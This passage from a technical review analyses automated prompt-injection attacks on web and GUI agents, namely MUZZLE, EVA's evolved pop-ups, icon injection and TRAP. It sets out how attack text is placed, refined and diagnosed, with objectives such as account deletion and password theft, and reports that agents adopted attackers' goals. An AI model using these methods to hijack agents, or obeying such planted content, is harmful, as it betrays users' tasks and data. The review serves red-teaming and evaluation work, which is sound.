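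Next, MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked element, runs the target again, and saves the first request to the model that contains the placeholder. To test a candidate text, it swaps the text into this saved request and calls the model once. This takes much less compute than a whole rollout, so MUZZLE can test many candidates. It refines the text with a version of PAIR, a method from chatbot red-teaming in which one model writes an attack, another scores the response, and the first revises the attack. A single call can only show whether the model starts to leave the user's task, so MUZZLE still needs a full run to check whether the agent completes the attacker's task.

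MUZZLE then plants the best text and runs the target from start to finish. A judge model labels the outcome a success, a partial success or a failure. In a partial success, the agent adopts the attacker's goal but doesn't complete it. A program can also check the result, for example by testing whether a repository still exists.

After a failure, the judge looks for the cause. If the text reached the model and the model ignored it, MUZZLE writes a new text. If the text never reached the model or was too long for the field, MUZZLE moves to the next place on its list. AgentVigil would score both cases zero, without distinguishing between them.

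This diagnosis requires more access than AgentVigil has. Syros and colleagues call their attacker black-box because it never sees the model's weights, but it reads the traffic between the agent and its model. A tester can read this traffic for an agent on their own machine, though usually not for one that runs on someone else's servers.

### The 44 attacks

Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE on four web applications: a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. The ten attacker objectives included deleting an account, adding a stranger to a code repository and stealing a password. The targets were two open-source agents, BrowserUse and Agent-E, and three models. The researchers ran MUZZLE five times for each combination they tested and report 44 attacks.

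That number matches the count of successful runs in their results:

| Target | Applications | Runs | Agent adopted the goal | Agent completed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse with GPT-4o | All | 55 | 43 | 18 |
| BrowserUse with GPT-4.1 | Forum | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| BrowserUse with Qwen3-VL-32B | Forum | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent-E with GPT-4o | Code hosting | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | | 100 | 71 | 44 |

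Several of the 44 attacks achieve the same objective on the same target, so they are not 44 different weaknesses. The 44% is also not a success rate per attempt, because MUZZLE could plant several texts in a single run.

The gap between adopting and completing the attacker's goal differs between models. On the forum, GPT-4o adopted the goal in 12 of 15 runs but completed it in only seven, often returning to the user's task partway through. GPT-4.1 adopted it in ten runs and completed it in all ten. The agent's design also matters. With GPT-4o on the code-hosting site, BrowserUse completed three attacks and Agent-E completed seven. In Agent-E, one component plans and another controls the browser, reporting back only whether each step succeeded. The planner can't see what the browser component is doing, so it can't intervene.

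Three of the 44 attacks crossed from one application to another. In two of them, text on the marketplace led the agent to delete a table in the database tool. In the third, a comment on the code-hosting site led it to log in to the forum with stored credentials and delete the user's account. Experiments on saved pages, such as AdvAgent's, can't reveal attacks like these because the agent can't move from a saved page to another application.

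With BrowserUse and GPT-4o, retrying after failures doubled the number of attacks MUZZLE completed. Nine succeeded with the first planted text, 14 had succeeded after one revision, and 18 after five. The database attack needed more revisions than most. It first worked after two, and succeeded in a second run only after five.

Syros and colleagues also tested the choice of place and the refined text separately, with retries turned off and the objective of adding a stranger to a repository. MUZZLE's choice of place combined with its refined text worked in two of five runs, while the other eight combinations of place and text failed every time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the alternatives because the fixed place was an issue title too short to hold any of the texts, and five runs is a very small sample. In the main experiment, no attack with this objective was completed before the first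 revision.

MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for the template from WASP, a benchmark of handcrafted attacks on web agents. But Syros and colleagues chose objectives for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so the 86.7% shows that a finished attack usually works again, not how often the search finds one.

None of the agents had dedicated defences against prompt injection. For newer agents, *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adapted MUZZLE reached 14% on Claude Opus 4.6, 8% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. This version could write only in one fixed comment and had ten rollouts per task.

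### What each design costs

Syros and colleagues report how long MUZZLE takes, but not what it costs or how many queries it makes. One successful run on the forum took about 15 minutes. Running the target took five minutes, and setting up and resetting the websites took slightly longer. Refining the text took only two minutes, although MUZZLE tries most of its candidates at that stage.

The procedure does imply a minimum number of rollouts. Each of the 55 runs with BrowserUse and GPT-4o required one rollout to record the attacker's objective, one to run the target with a placeholder, and at least one to plant a finished text. MUZZLE also had to record the user's task 25 times, if objectives on the same task shared a recording. That is 190 rollouts for 18 completed attacks, or about 10.6 per success, before counting any retries.

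The table below uses these numbers in the cost formula to compare the three designs. It assumes $2 per rollout, as in the earlier example, and leaves out the cost of writing, judging and training. For AdvAgent, F is 2,400 attempts and k is 1.03. For AgentVigil, F is 1,065 rollouts. With five attempts per task and a 65% success rate, its k is between 3.7 and 7.7, depending on which attempt succeeds. MUZZLE starts again for every objective, so all its rollouts count towards k.

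| Cost per success if the one-off cost is spread over | 10 successes | 100 successes | 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAgent | $482 | $50 | $7 |
| AgentVigil | $220–$228 | $29–$37 | $10–$18 |
| MUZZLE | At least $21 | At least $21 | At least $21 |

The values of k come from different targets and tasks, so the table shows how the costs scale but can't be used to rank the systems. Live search for each case is cheapest when a tester wants a few dozen successes. A trained generator is cheaper only when the tester wants many more. On these numbers, AdvAgent becomes cheaper than MUZZLE after about 250 successes. Those successes must all come from the same target model, because AdvAgent's attacks transferred poorly. If developers replace the model every few months, the tester may never reach that number.

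AdvAgent cost far less than the table suggests because it ran only one step per attempt. At an assumed two cents per step, its 2,400 attempts would cost $48 instead of $4,800. Testing whether the agent completes an attack, however, requires paying for full runs.

Search can also cost more per success because it succeeds less often. *Agent Against Agent* compares PAIR and TAP, a related method that explores several lines of revision at once, with attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent, a benchmark for tool-using agents, PAIR succeeded in 1% of cases and TAP in 8%, while the two best trained attackers succeeded in 96% and 100%. The paper attributes this gap to training accumulating lessons across cases, while search starts each case from scratch. The comparison did not equalise total cost, and the trained attackers had already used many queries before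 the test began.

### What each design can adapt to

AdvAgent adapts to new pages and to new arguments for the same action, but it can't adjust to a refusal because its generator finishes training before the test starts. AdvAgent must also be retrained for a new model.

AgentVigil's templates transfer to new tasks and some new models. During the search, AgentVigil adapts to the target only by favouring templates that succeed more often. It gets no information about why an attack failed, so it can't revise the attack to address the cause.

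MUZZLE adjusts the most to a particular failure, since it can change both the attack text and where it is placed. The same procedure worked on different sites, agents and models without manual changes. But it doesn't reuse what it finds for one objective on the next, and each time it has to find a place, refine a text and run the target again.

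## EVA's experiment on appearance and wording

AdvAgent, AgentVigil and MUZZLE plant text, but a tester using a false pop-up can also vary its size, position and colours. Trying every text in every layout multiplies the number of runs, so it helps to know which changes affect the agent. Lu and colleagues ran a pilot study on this for the published version of EVA (*Findings of ACL*, July 2026).

The study asks whether pop-up attacks depend more on what the agent sees or on what it believes. An attack has to get through three steps:

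P(success) = P(read) × P(accept | read) × P(hit | accept)

For the attack to succeed, the agent must read the pop-up, accept that it should respond, and click in the right place. Reading and clicking accurately depend on perception, while accepting depends on understanding. If an agent already reads almost every pop-up, making the pop-up bigger can't raise that rate by much.

### Eighteen layouts and one text

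Lu and colleagues sampled 100 tasks from their benchmark, which uses static copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube pages. Every pop-up carried the same text and was opaque on a white background. The pop-ups came in three sizes, three horizontal positions and two text colours (black and red), making 18 layouts. The largest had almost five times the area of the smallest. The targets were the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the older closed model GPT-4V.

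They then compared the results with those of EVA's main experiments, which evolved the wording of the pop-ups:

| Attack success rate | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed text, worst to best of 18 layouts | 13.3%–19.4% | 28.3%–40.0% |
| Seed texts, before any rewriting | 16.2% | 23.6% |
| Evolved texts | 68.4% | 61.4% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that once a pop-up is visible and legible, an attack's success depends on how the agent interprets it. In the abstract of the published paper, they write less cautiously that visual variations have "negligible impact". EVA therefore evolves only the wording.

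### How much of the spread is chance

Measured success rates would differ between layouts even if layout had no effect. For n independent trials with a true success rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 trials per layout, that is 3.7 percentage points at a rate of 16%, roughly the middle of Qwen's range, and 4.7 points at 34%, roughly the middle of GPT-4V's. The highest and lowest of 18 such measurements typically lie about 3.6 standard errors apart, so chance alone would produce a spread of about 13 points for Qwen and 17 for GPT-4V. The observed spreads were smaller, at 6.1 and 11.7 points.

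However, the number of trials is unclear. With 100 trials per layout, every rate would be a whole percentage, but most of the reported rates are not. The rates quoted in the paper's text all match whole numbers of successes out of 180. With 180 trials, chance would produce spreads of about 10 and 13 points, still larger than the observed ones. Using the same tasks for every layout would also narrow the expected spread, because easy and hard tasks would affect all layouts alike.

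Lu and colleagues emphasise that changing the text from black to red in the middle position lowered Qwen's rate from 19.4% to 14.4%, although one might expect red to seem more urgent. The standard error of that difference is about five points with 100 trials and four with 180, so the drop is no evidence that red text works worse.

These results also do not show that layout has no effect. With 100 trials per layout, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two layouts is about ten percentage points for Qwen and 13 for GPT-4V. The experiment could therefore miss a ten-point gain, which would be a large improvement on a rate of 16%. A tester would need about 940 independent trials per layout to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 16% to 21%.

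The gains from rewriting are far too large for chance to explain. They come to 52 points for Qwen and 38 for GPT-4V.

### An uneven comparison

The evolved texts came from a search in which a language model rewrote a pop-up's text whenever an agent resisted it, addressing that kind of resistance, with up to five rounds per run. Nobody searched for a good layout in the same way. The pilot reports an average for each layout, and these averages can be almost equal even if each task has a layout that works well for it. For example, if each of the 18 layouts worked on a random 16% of tasks, independently of the others, at least one layout would work on 96% of tasks. The true figure is probably much lower, because an agent that ignores a pop-up on the left will often ignore it on the right too. But a fair comparison with optimised wording would have to report the share of tasks on which at least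 one layout works.

The baselines don't match either. Attacks on GPT-4V succeeded at least 28.3% of the time in every layout of the pilot, but the seed texts succeeded only 23.6% of the time in the main experiment. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for all 18 layouts being above that baseline. The pilot's fixed text may have been better than the average seed, its sampled tasks may have been easier, or its layouts may have worked better on GPT-4V than the main experiment's. If the gain from evolved wording is measured from the pilot's best layout, it falls from 38 points to 21 for GPT-4V but barely changes for Qwen, at 49 points. The gain also varied between sites, and on Gmail the evolved texts fooled GPT-4V less often than the seeds did.

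The pilot also can't show whether layout matters more for a persuasive text, because it varied the layout of only one text and never combined the evolved texts with different layouts. If that one text doesn't persuade an agent, a better layout only makes the agent read something it will reject.

EVA's way of judging success may also hide an effect of layout. When the position of a click leaves the outcome unclear, a judge model infers the intended button from the agent's reasoning, regardless of whether the click was accurate. If the pilot used this judge, an attack could still count as successful when the agent tried to accept a small pop-up but missed its button. The measurement would then largely exclude the third factor in the formula.

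Lu and colleagues had given more weight to perception in the first version of EVA, in 2025, which evolved layout along with wording. They concluded that visual attention, "rather than semantic understanding alone", plays a central role. One piece of evidence was that a pop-up in the middle of the screen drew the model's attention to a single button, while a link in a chat window left its attention spread over the conversation. Against GLM-4v-Plus, evolved attacks succeeded 80% of the time as pop-ups and 26% as chat links. Against GPT-4V, the rates were almost equal, at 46% and 42%. The texts differed between the two settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of appearance either.

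### What the original pop-up study found

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) changed one part of a pop-up at a time. The default pop-up summarises the user's own task, tells the agent where to click and has a confirmation label. They measured success as the share of steps with a pop-up on screen in which the agent clicked it. Some agents see only a screenshot, while others also get numbered tags on the clickable elements and a written list of them.

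| Version of the pop-up | Desktop, screenshot only (GPT-4-Turbo) | Desktop, with tags (GPT-4-Turbo) | Web, with tags (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Half the size | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| No text | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| False virus warning instead of the user's task | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| A guess at the user's task | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| No coordinates or tag number for the button | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |

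The first three rows support Lu and colleagues. Halving the pop-up's size lowered the attack's success rate by at most six points, while removing the words made the attack fail almost every time. Changing the pop-up's topic also had large effects, though they depended on the agent. The virus warning worked almost as well as the default pop-up on the screenshot-only agent but almost never worked on GPT-4o.

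The last row is harder to fit into a contrast between seeing and believing. Leaving out the button's coordinates is a change of wording, but it mattered most for the agent that had to find the button by sight. Zhang, Yu and Yang explain that this agent struggles to locate the pop-up. The coordinates made up for its poor vision, so better wording can improve an attack through the third factor in the formula without making the agent more willing to believe the pop-up.

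The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this. In 50 successful attacks on the screenshot-only agent, the agent mentioned the click target in its reasoning 88% of the time and the summary of the user's task only 2% of the time. In some other cases, the agent described the correct next step for the user's task but then followed the pop-up's click instruction instead.

### Does more reasoning help?

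If agents fail mainly because they judge pop-ups badly, letting them think for longer should make them safer. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this on phone agents in *GhostEI-Bench*, using 110 cases that mostly involve false overlays and notifications. Their vulnerability rate is the share of cases in which the attack fully or partly succeeded. They calculate it after excluding cases in which the agent failed through lack of skill, such as misreading the interface, which made up 18% to 42% of cases, depending on the agent.

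Turning on explicit reasoning left Gemini 2.5 Pro's vulnerability rate at 40% and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 55% to 60%. Having the agent review its own actions lowered GPT-4o's rate from 55% to 49% and that of a chat version of GPT-5 from 42% to 35%. Each rate rests on about 80 cases, so all of these changes could be due to chance. On the same attacks, the standard GPT-5 had a much lower rate than the rest, at 16%. Chen and colleagues designed their judge to assign each failure to perception, recognition or reasoning, but they don't report the share of each in their main results.

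### When items compete for a click

A pop-up appears alone in the foreground, but on a shopping page an agent chooses among many similar items, and there appearance can matter a great deal. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved pages from five shopping, travel and news sites and changed the look of the first item but not its text. They tested 48 variants on four agents, with 50 trials for each variant on each site. None of the pages contained an attack.

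Coloured backgrounds raised the item's share of clicks by 11.7 percentage points on average. Enlarging the item by half raised its share from 32% to 68% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Moving it to a sidebar lowered its share from 26% to 6% for UI-TARS-7B and from 36% to 6% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. Text colour and typeface made little difference overall.

These results agree with EVA's pilot on text colour but not on size. They also show that background colour has a strong effect, which the pilot did not test because every pop-up had the same white background. The results most likely differ on size because a small visual advantage can decide between items that would serve the user equally well, whereas an agent facing a pop-up has to decide whether to respond at all, and a larger box gives it no new reason to do so. The agents in Yu and colleagues' study still relied heavily on words, since blurring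 an item's picture had little effect but blurring the whole item, including its text, sharply reduced clicks.

EVA's result shouldn't be applied to an attacker who plants a false product listing or search result, who is in the position Yu and colleagues studied.

### Icons that lead the agent astray

*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes semantic-level UI element injection, an attack that makes no false claims but adds harmless icons to a screenshot so that the agent clicks in the wrong place.

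A vision-language model receives the screenshot, the instruction and the position of the correct element, and proposes up to three icons and where to put them. A program finds the closest matches in a large pool of real interface icons and pastes them in. It rejects any icon that covers too much of the correct element or looks too much like it. The target agent then clicks. Each round tries three proposals, and if all three fail, the icons from the best one stay on the screenshot for the next round. Over five rounds, the agent sees up to 15 versions of the screenshot.

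The researchers used 885 screenshots and optimised the icons against one of two models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B or GUI-Owl-7B. The table gives the share of screenshots on which each agent missed the correct element at least once:

| Target agent | Random icons | Icons optimised against UI-TARS | Icons optimised against GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% | 31.7% | 32.9% |
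| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4% | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 23.4% | 51.6% | 51.8% |

The random baseline stops at 15 icons in total, while the search could place up to 45, so some of the gap comes from extra attempts. The click locations are better evidence. Yang and colleagues kept the attack running after the first miss on a screenshot. In the later attempts, UI-TARS clicked one of the injected icons 22.7% of the time when the icons had been optimised against it, compared with 0.75% for random icons. The figure was only 2.8% for icons optimised against GUI-Owl, so although the confusion transfers between models, control over where the agent clicks mostly doesn't.

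In terms of the formula, the injected icons cause a failure of perception, because they interfere with locating an element rather than giving the agent an instruction to believe. Yang and colleagues still found that what the icons depict makes a large difference, since well-chosen icons attract clicks and random ones don't. However, their attacker is powerful, because it knows the current instruction and the correct element and can draw anywhere on the screen. Making the agent miss the correct element is also a weaker outcome than EVA's, where the agent presses the attacker's button.

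### Changing what a picture means

Pictures can also influence what an agent prefers. In *TRAP*, Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025) consider an agent that must pick the most desirable of several images. The attacker can alter one image but has no access to the agent's weights. Like the earlier attack by Wu and colleagues, TRAP uses CLIP as a stand-in model, but it regenerates the whole image instead of making small changes to its pixels.

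TRAP converts the picture into a CLIP vector and adjusts that vector to minimise

L = λ₁ · LPIPS(x′, x) + λ₂ · [1 − cos(e′, z)] + λ₃ · ‖d′ − d‖²

Here x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, and LPIPS measures how different they look. The vector e′ represents the altered picture and z represents a text that describes appealing qualities, so the second term moves the picture closer to that description. The vectors d and d′ hold the features that make the picture distinctive, such as its colours and shapes, and the third term keeps d and d′ similar. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each term counts. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, turns the adjusted vector back into a picture, and TRAP then runs the agent repeatedly to measure how often it chooses that picture.

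Kang and colleagues report a 100% success rate on LLaVA-34B, Gemma 3 and Mistral 3.1, using everyday photographs. The search stops and counts as a success once the agent picks the altered picture at least as often as chance, or 1/n of the time with n pictures, so the 100% rate doesn't mean that the agent picks the picture every time.

The task is also very different from dealing with a pop-up on a working page, but TRAP does change an agent's choice through the meaning of a picture that contains no written message. Lu and colleagues contrast visual appearance with semantic content, while TRAP's pictures combine the two. The pilot varied only the size, horizontal position and text colour of a box whose message stayed the same.

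### What this means for a tester

For clearly visible pop-ups on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4V, changing the wording raised the attack success rate far more than changing the layout. The size of the advantage is uncertain, especially for GPT-4V, because the comparison was unfair and the baselines did not match. However, the same pattern appeared with other models in the original pop-up study.

That is enough to justify EVA's decision to search over wording first. Trying each text in all 18 layouts would take 18 times as many runs, and the pilot gives little reason to expect much benefit. Once the search has found a text that works, testing it in a few different layouts would take few extra runs and would show whether layout matters more for persuasive texts. A separate search over appearance is worthwhile when the planted content competes with other items on the page, or when the target agent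 has trouble locating the element it is trying to click.

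## EVA: evolving the wording of false pop-ups

EVA varies only the text of a pop-up, because wording mattered far more than layout in the pilot study. During discovery, it rewrites a pop-up until the target agent accepts it, then derives general rules from the successful runs. During deployment, a language model uses these rules to write new attacks without querying the target again. Lu and colleagues hope this avoids the trade-off between efficiency and adaptability.

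### The search over texts

The search looks for the text c that solves

maximise over c: score(R′, A′)

where (R′, A′) = π(I, Overlay(S, c, v))

Overlay draws a pop-up containing the text c on the screenshot S. The pop-up's position, size and colours, together denoted v, stay fixed. R′ and A′ are the agent's reasoning and action on the altered screenshot, and the score is higher when they match the attacker's goal. EVA is a black-box method, so it searches by trial and error.

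EVA keeps a single text and rewrites it after each failure, for at most five iterations, whereas many evolutionary algorithms test a population of candidates and breed new ones from the best. It needs at most five calls to the target, while a population of 20 texts would need 100 over five generations. Lu and colleagues also want a clear record of which change came before which response, because EVA later extracts its rules from that record.

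The drawback is that EVA replaces each text with the next one even if the new one is worse, and it can't return to the earlier text. The search therefore selects almost nothing, and success depends mainly on how good each rewrite is.

A two-stage evaluator determines what to change. First, a program compares the agent's click with the known positions of the attacker's button and the close button. If the click landed anywhere else, a language model reads the agent's reasoning to find out what happened. The program costs almost nothing to run, so EVA pays for the language model only in unclear cases.

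| What the agent did | Diagnosis | What EVA changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the attacker's button | Success | Nothing, and the search stops |
| Closed the pop-up or explained why it would not respond | Rejection | Adds trust, by making the text resemble an official system message |
| Carried on without engaging with the pop-up | Neglect | Adds urgency, by presenting the pop-up as something the agent must deal with before it can continue |

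Rejection means the agent read the pop-up but did not accept it. Neglect is harder to interpret, because the agent may have read the pop-up and ignored it or may never have noticed it. Urgent wording can help only if the agent read the pop-up. A bigger box might help if the agent never noticed it, but EVA never changes the box.

### Why trust and urgency

Lu and colleagues limit the rewrites to these two themes because 96.6% of successful evolved texts fell under them. That percentage doesn't show that the themes work better than others. By Bayes' rule,

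P(success | theme) = P(theme | success) × P(success) / P(theme)

If 96.6% of all the texts tried had used these themes, successful or not, the themes would have had no advantage.

The 96.6% figure may come from the first version of EVA, from May 2025. In it, Lu and colleagues classified successful attacks as persuasive (49.8%), urgent (40.0%), based on authority (6.8%), or based on social proof or threats (3.4% together). The first three add up to 96.6%. If so, "trust" mostly means general persuasion, not official-sounding messages. Only 0.3% of successful pop-ups relied on authority, but the generator was told to write pop-ups in an excited, enthusiastic, persuasive or confident tone, so it may rarely have tried authority.

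### An invented run

Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest kettle on a copy of a shopping site. EVA covers part of the page with a plain notice unrelated to kettles, and the agent clicks the close button. The program records a rejection, and EVA rewrites the notice to look like a message from the site's own software.

This time the agent clicks a product behind the pop-up instead of either button, so the judge reads the agent's reasoning. The reasoning mentions prices but not the notice, so the judge records neglect. EVA then rewrites the text to suggest that the agent must answer the notice before it can search for a kettle. The agent clicks the attacker's button, and EVA's search ends after three calls.

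A reasoning model now examines the whole record and writes a rule that gives the kind of site, the theme that worked, and a message template with blanks. Here the rule would list shopping as the kind of site and urgency as the theme. However, the final text also kept the official tone from the second attempt, so the record can't show whether urgency alone would have been enough. To find out, a tester would have to run the agent on versions with only one of the two changes.

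### Using the rule library

In deployment, EVA's input includes which application the agent is using but not the user's instruction or the agent's reasoning. EVA identifies the type of site, retrieves the matching rules, and uses GPT-5-Thinking-Nano to fill in a template with details from the page. This produces a finished attack without any calls to the target.

Without those calls, EVA also can't detect when a rule has stopped working. It adjusts to refusals only during discovery, so if a developer updates the agent, the rules stay the same until someone runs the search again.

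The quality of the rules depends on how EVA recognises success. In the current version, a single successful call ends the search, so if an agent's responses vary between calls, an unreliable text can pass by luck. A text that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five calls, even if rewriting never improves it. The first version tested each pop-up ten times and accepted it only after seven successes, a test the same text would pass about 1% of the time. That test could take up to 100 calls per pop-up, over ten rounds of ten. The current version is less reliable but needs far fewer calls.

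### The benchmark and the results

The full benchmark has 252 tasks on the four static site copies from the pilot study. Lu and colleagues adapted the 63 shopping tasks from WebArena, an established set of web tasks, and generated the other 189 in a similar style.

The five targets were GPT-4V, two general open models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B), and two open models trained to operate interfaces (GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B). The first of three baselines used the seed texts without rewriting them. The second used a language model to write an attack based on the page, without rules. The third was the pop-up attack by Zhang, Yu and Yang, in the version that guesses the user's task.

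EVA's average attack success rate ranged from 59% to 85% across the five targets, compared with 34% to 55% for the model writing unaided. With 252 tasks, this gap is too large to plausibly be chance. But Lu and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the unaided attacks. If it was weaker than GPT-5-Thinking-Nano, some of the gap comes from the stronger model rather than the rules.

EVA did best in 18 of the 20 combinations of target and site. The exceptions were GUI-Owl on YouTube and GPT-4V on Gmail. In the Gmail case, EVA reached only 18.5% and did worse than its own seeds. GPT-4V's average over the four sites was 61.4%, so its average on the other three was about 76%. A tester who saw only the overall average would not know that the email rules had failed on this model.

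The paper mentions no held-out tasks. If EVA was tested on the same 252 tasks it derived its rules from, the results show that the rules work on those tasks, but not how well they transfer to new ones. The paper also doesn't give the number of trials. The 18.5% is consistent with 35 successes in 189 trials, which could be three trials on each of 63 tasks. Repeated trials on one task provide less evidence than the same number of trials on different tasks.

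The GPT-4V results are hard to reproduce. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the preview model that Lu and colleagues name on 6 December 2024, five months before the first version of EVA appeared. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they ran it. The other four targets are small, and none of the five is close to the frontier agents of 2026. Against those agents, Xiong and colleagues needed up to ten full runs per case to reach success rates between 24% and 54%.

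Xiong and colleagues say that EVA tests a single decision, while they count an attack as successful only if the agent also completes the user's task. This requirement matters for stealth because a user is more likely to notice an attack that stops the agent from finishing its work.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, tests pop-ups more realistically than EVA by showing them in the middle of a running task. One model summarises the three most recent screenshots, and another writes a pop-up to match. The agent can dismiss the pop-up and continue working, whereas EVA's static pages give it no chance to notice a wrong click and correct it.

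### Is EVA cheaper?

Lu and colleagues report no prices, token counts or running times. Their baselines also don't include a trained generator or live search, the two expensive approaches EVA is supposed to improve on. The experiments therefore show that EVA has a higher success rate than cheap methods, but they don't measure how much less it costs than expensive ones.

If EVA's discovery phase runs once on each of the 252 tasks, its procedure allows at most 1,260 calls to a target. At the two cents per call assumed earlier for AdvAgent, those calls would cost about $25, not counting the judge, the rewrites and the rules. AdvAgent needed 2,400 calls to collect its training data, so EVA's discovery phase would be cheaper, though the two systems attack different tasks.

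Whether discovering the rules is worth even $25 depends on how the tester uses them. Suppose unaided attacks work 45% of the time and attacks written with the rules work 70% of the time, both within the reported ranges. The rules then reduce the average number of attempts per success from about 2.2 to 1.4.

| Where the tester uses the attacks | Cost per attempt | Saving per success | Successes needed to recover $25 |
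|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisions on static pages | $0.02 | $0.016 | About 1,600 |
| Complete runs of the agent | $2.00 | $1.59 | About 16 |

So letting a model write attacks unaided would usually be cheaper for the kind of test Lu and colleagues ran. EVA's design makes more economic sense if a tester discovers rules on cheap static pages and then uses them in expensive full runs. That only works if rules learned from single clicks remain effective over a whole task, and the static benchmark can't show whether they do.

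### What the iteration count includes

Lu and colleagues report that EVA turned seeds into successful attacks in 1.18 to 1.71 iterations on average, depending on the target. It isn't clear whether these averages include seeds that still failed after five iterations. The paper's counts of successful seeds add up to its totals for mutations, so either every seed eventually worked or the failures are missing.

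Averaging iterations over only the successful seeds could greatly understate the cost of a search. In an invented example, EVA starts with 100 seeds. Forty succeed in the first iteration, eight in the second and two in the third, while the other 50 fail in all five iterations. The successful seeds took 1.24 iterations on average, but the whole search took 312 iterations for 50 successes, or 6.2 per success.

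The low averages also mean that EVA rarely needed its later iterations. If every success took at least one iteration, an average of 1.18 implies that at least 82% of successes came in the first. Repeated tries without any improvement would produce similar averages. If each iteration succeeds with probability p, the expected number of iterations is 1/p, which is 1.18 for p = 85% and 1.69 for p = 59%, the highest and lowest success rates that EVA reached in deployment. The match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the first rewrite working about as well as the finished rules and later rewrites only adding more tries.

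### What the first version tested

The first version of EVA covered more kinds of attack. Besides pop-ups, it planted links in chats, false payment requests and misleading prompts in email. It kept a bank of words instead of a rule library, and promoted the words that had distracted the agent.

It also included an experiment on transfer between models. The researchers evolved pop-ups on one source model and tried them on six targets. Each cell shows the success rate before and after evolution:

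| Target agent | Evolved on GLM-4v-Plus | Evolved on GPT-4o | Evolved on Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4v-Plus | 48% → 80% | 40% → 38% | 10% → 40% |
| GPT-4V | 36% → 46% | 26% → 24% | 2% → 48% |
| GPT-4o | 36% → 48% | 30% → 26% | 2% → 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14% → 30% | 6% → 14% | 0% → 20% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 10% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 2% → 12% |
| OS-Atlas-Base | 20% → 46% | 10% → 18% | 0% → 26% |

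Evolving pop-ups on GLM-4v-Plus or Qwen2.5-VL raised the attack success rate on every target. Evolving them on GPT-4o didn't help against GPT-4o itself, although the small drops in that column could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues conclude that attacks from commercial models transfer better, but the table supports this only for GLM-4v-Plus. On the five models other than the source, attacks evolved on the open model Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 33% of the time on average, compared with 22% for those evolved on GPT-4o. A tester could therefore do some of the search on a cheap open model. These results are for individual evolved pop-ups, not for the rules that the later version distils.

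In another experiment, telling the generator the user's task raised the attack's success rate on all six models, from 24% to 48% on GLM-4v-Plus but only from 8% to 10% on UI-TARS. *LaSM* (2025), which shares some authors with EVA and studies how to defend against pop-ups, also reports that pop-ups related to the user's request do the most damage. The current version of EVA doesn't have access to the user's task in deployment.

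Lu and colleagues wrote in their statement of limitations that EVA relies only on an agent's outward behaviour, so it could find statistical associations but could not explain why an injection succeeded. They added that their synthetic test pages leave out much of what happens on real interfaces. The current version still relies only on outputs, but in it they draw two conclusions about what happens inside the models.

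### The "dense semantic attack space"

The first conclusion is that successful texts form a "dense, continuous semantic attack space" in a model's latent representation, the vectors in which it encodes meaning. If this were true, small changes to one successful attack would usually produce another. A simple search would then be enough to find attacks, and blocking one wording would leave many similar ones open.

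Lu and colleagues base the claim on the low iteration counts and on a plot in which successful texts lie close together. Such plots use an embedding model to convert each text into a vector and a projection to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions.

The density of a region would be

density = successful texts in the region / all texts tested in the region

The plot contains only successful texts, so it can't show what share of the texts in a region succeeded. If the failed texts lay in the same region, its density would not mean that texts there were more likely to succeed. The successful texts would also cluster simply because EVA pushes every text towards trust or urgency and builds many of them from shared rules.

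The plot also can't show every target's latent space. The researchers never had access to GPT-4V's internal vectors, and they don't name the embedding model they used instead. Two texts that are close together in one model's latent space may be far apart in another's.

The paper doesn't name its projection method either, which adds uncertainty. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) reviews the evidence on t-SNE, a common choice for such plots. It cites Chari and Pachter, who found that t-SNE and the similar method UMAP often misrepresent clusters and neighbourhoods in genetic data. It also cites a theoretical result that any projection into a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

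Low iteration counts are also weak evidence that successful attacks are close to the starting text, because a language model can replace the entire text in one iteration. The unaided model's success rate of 34% to 55% better supports the more modest claim that effective attacks on these five targets are common among the texts a capable model would write. This isn't true of every agent, since each success against Claude Haiku 5.5 took thousands of rollouts.

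A direct test of the claim would cost about $100. A tester could take 50 successful texts, write ten versions of each that differ from the original by increasing amounts, and run every version ten times, which makes 5,000 calls at two cents each. If the success rate fell slowly as the versions became less similar to the originals, that would support the claim. In the published abstract, Lu and colleagues write more cautiously that the rapid convergence "suggests" a dense space.

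### The "alignment paradox"

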